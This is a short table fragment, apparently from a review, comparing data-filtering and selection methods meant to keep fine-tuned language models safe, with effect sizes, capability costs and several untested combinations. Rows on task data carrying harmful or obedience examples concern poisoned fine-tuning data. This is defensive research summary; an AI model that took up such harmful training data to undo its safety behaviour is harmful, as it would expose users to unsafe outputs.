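| Selection by coverage, against random selection (Li and colleagues) | Safety | Llama 3.1 | No repeats reported | −4.2 | – | Unclear |
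| Exclusion with added safety data, against the same mixture unfiltered (*Shape it Up!*) | Task data with harmful examples | Llama 3.2 1B | No repeats reported | −4.7 | – | Unclear |
| Gradient filter with adaptive threshold, against no filter (*GradShield*) | Task data with obedience examples | Llama 3.1 | 5 | −74 | None on summaries | Yes |
| SafeTulu, against random removal (Reddy and colleagues) | Task and safety | Four models | 3 | −2.7 to −15.0 | At most 2.3 in three models, against all data | Yes |
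| Filtering, rewriting, refusals and educational text, against raw text (Maini and colleagues) | Pre-training text | One 1.7B design | No repeats reported | −18.8 | Similar | Probably |
| Revision without the three request filters | Safety | – | – | – | – | Untested |
| Perplexity limit on responses, then exclusion | Task | – | – | – | – | Untested |
| Gradient or activation filter on task data, with revised safety data | Task and safety | – | – | – | – | Untested |
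| Hard requests answered with explanations, plus harmless lookalikes | Safety | – | – | – | – | Untested |
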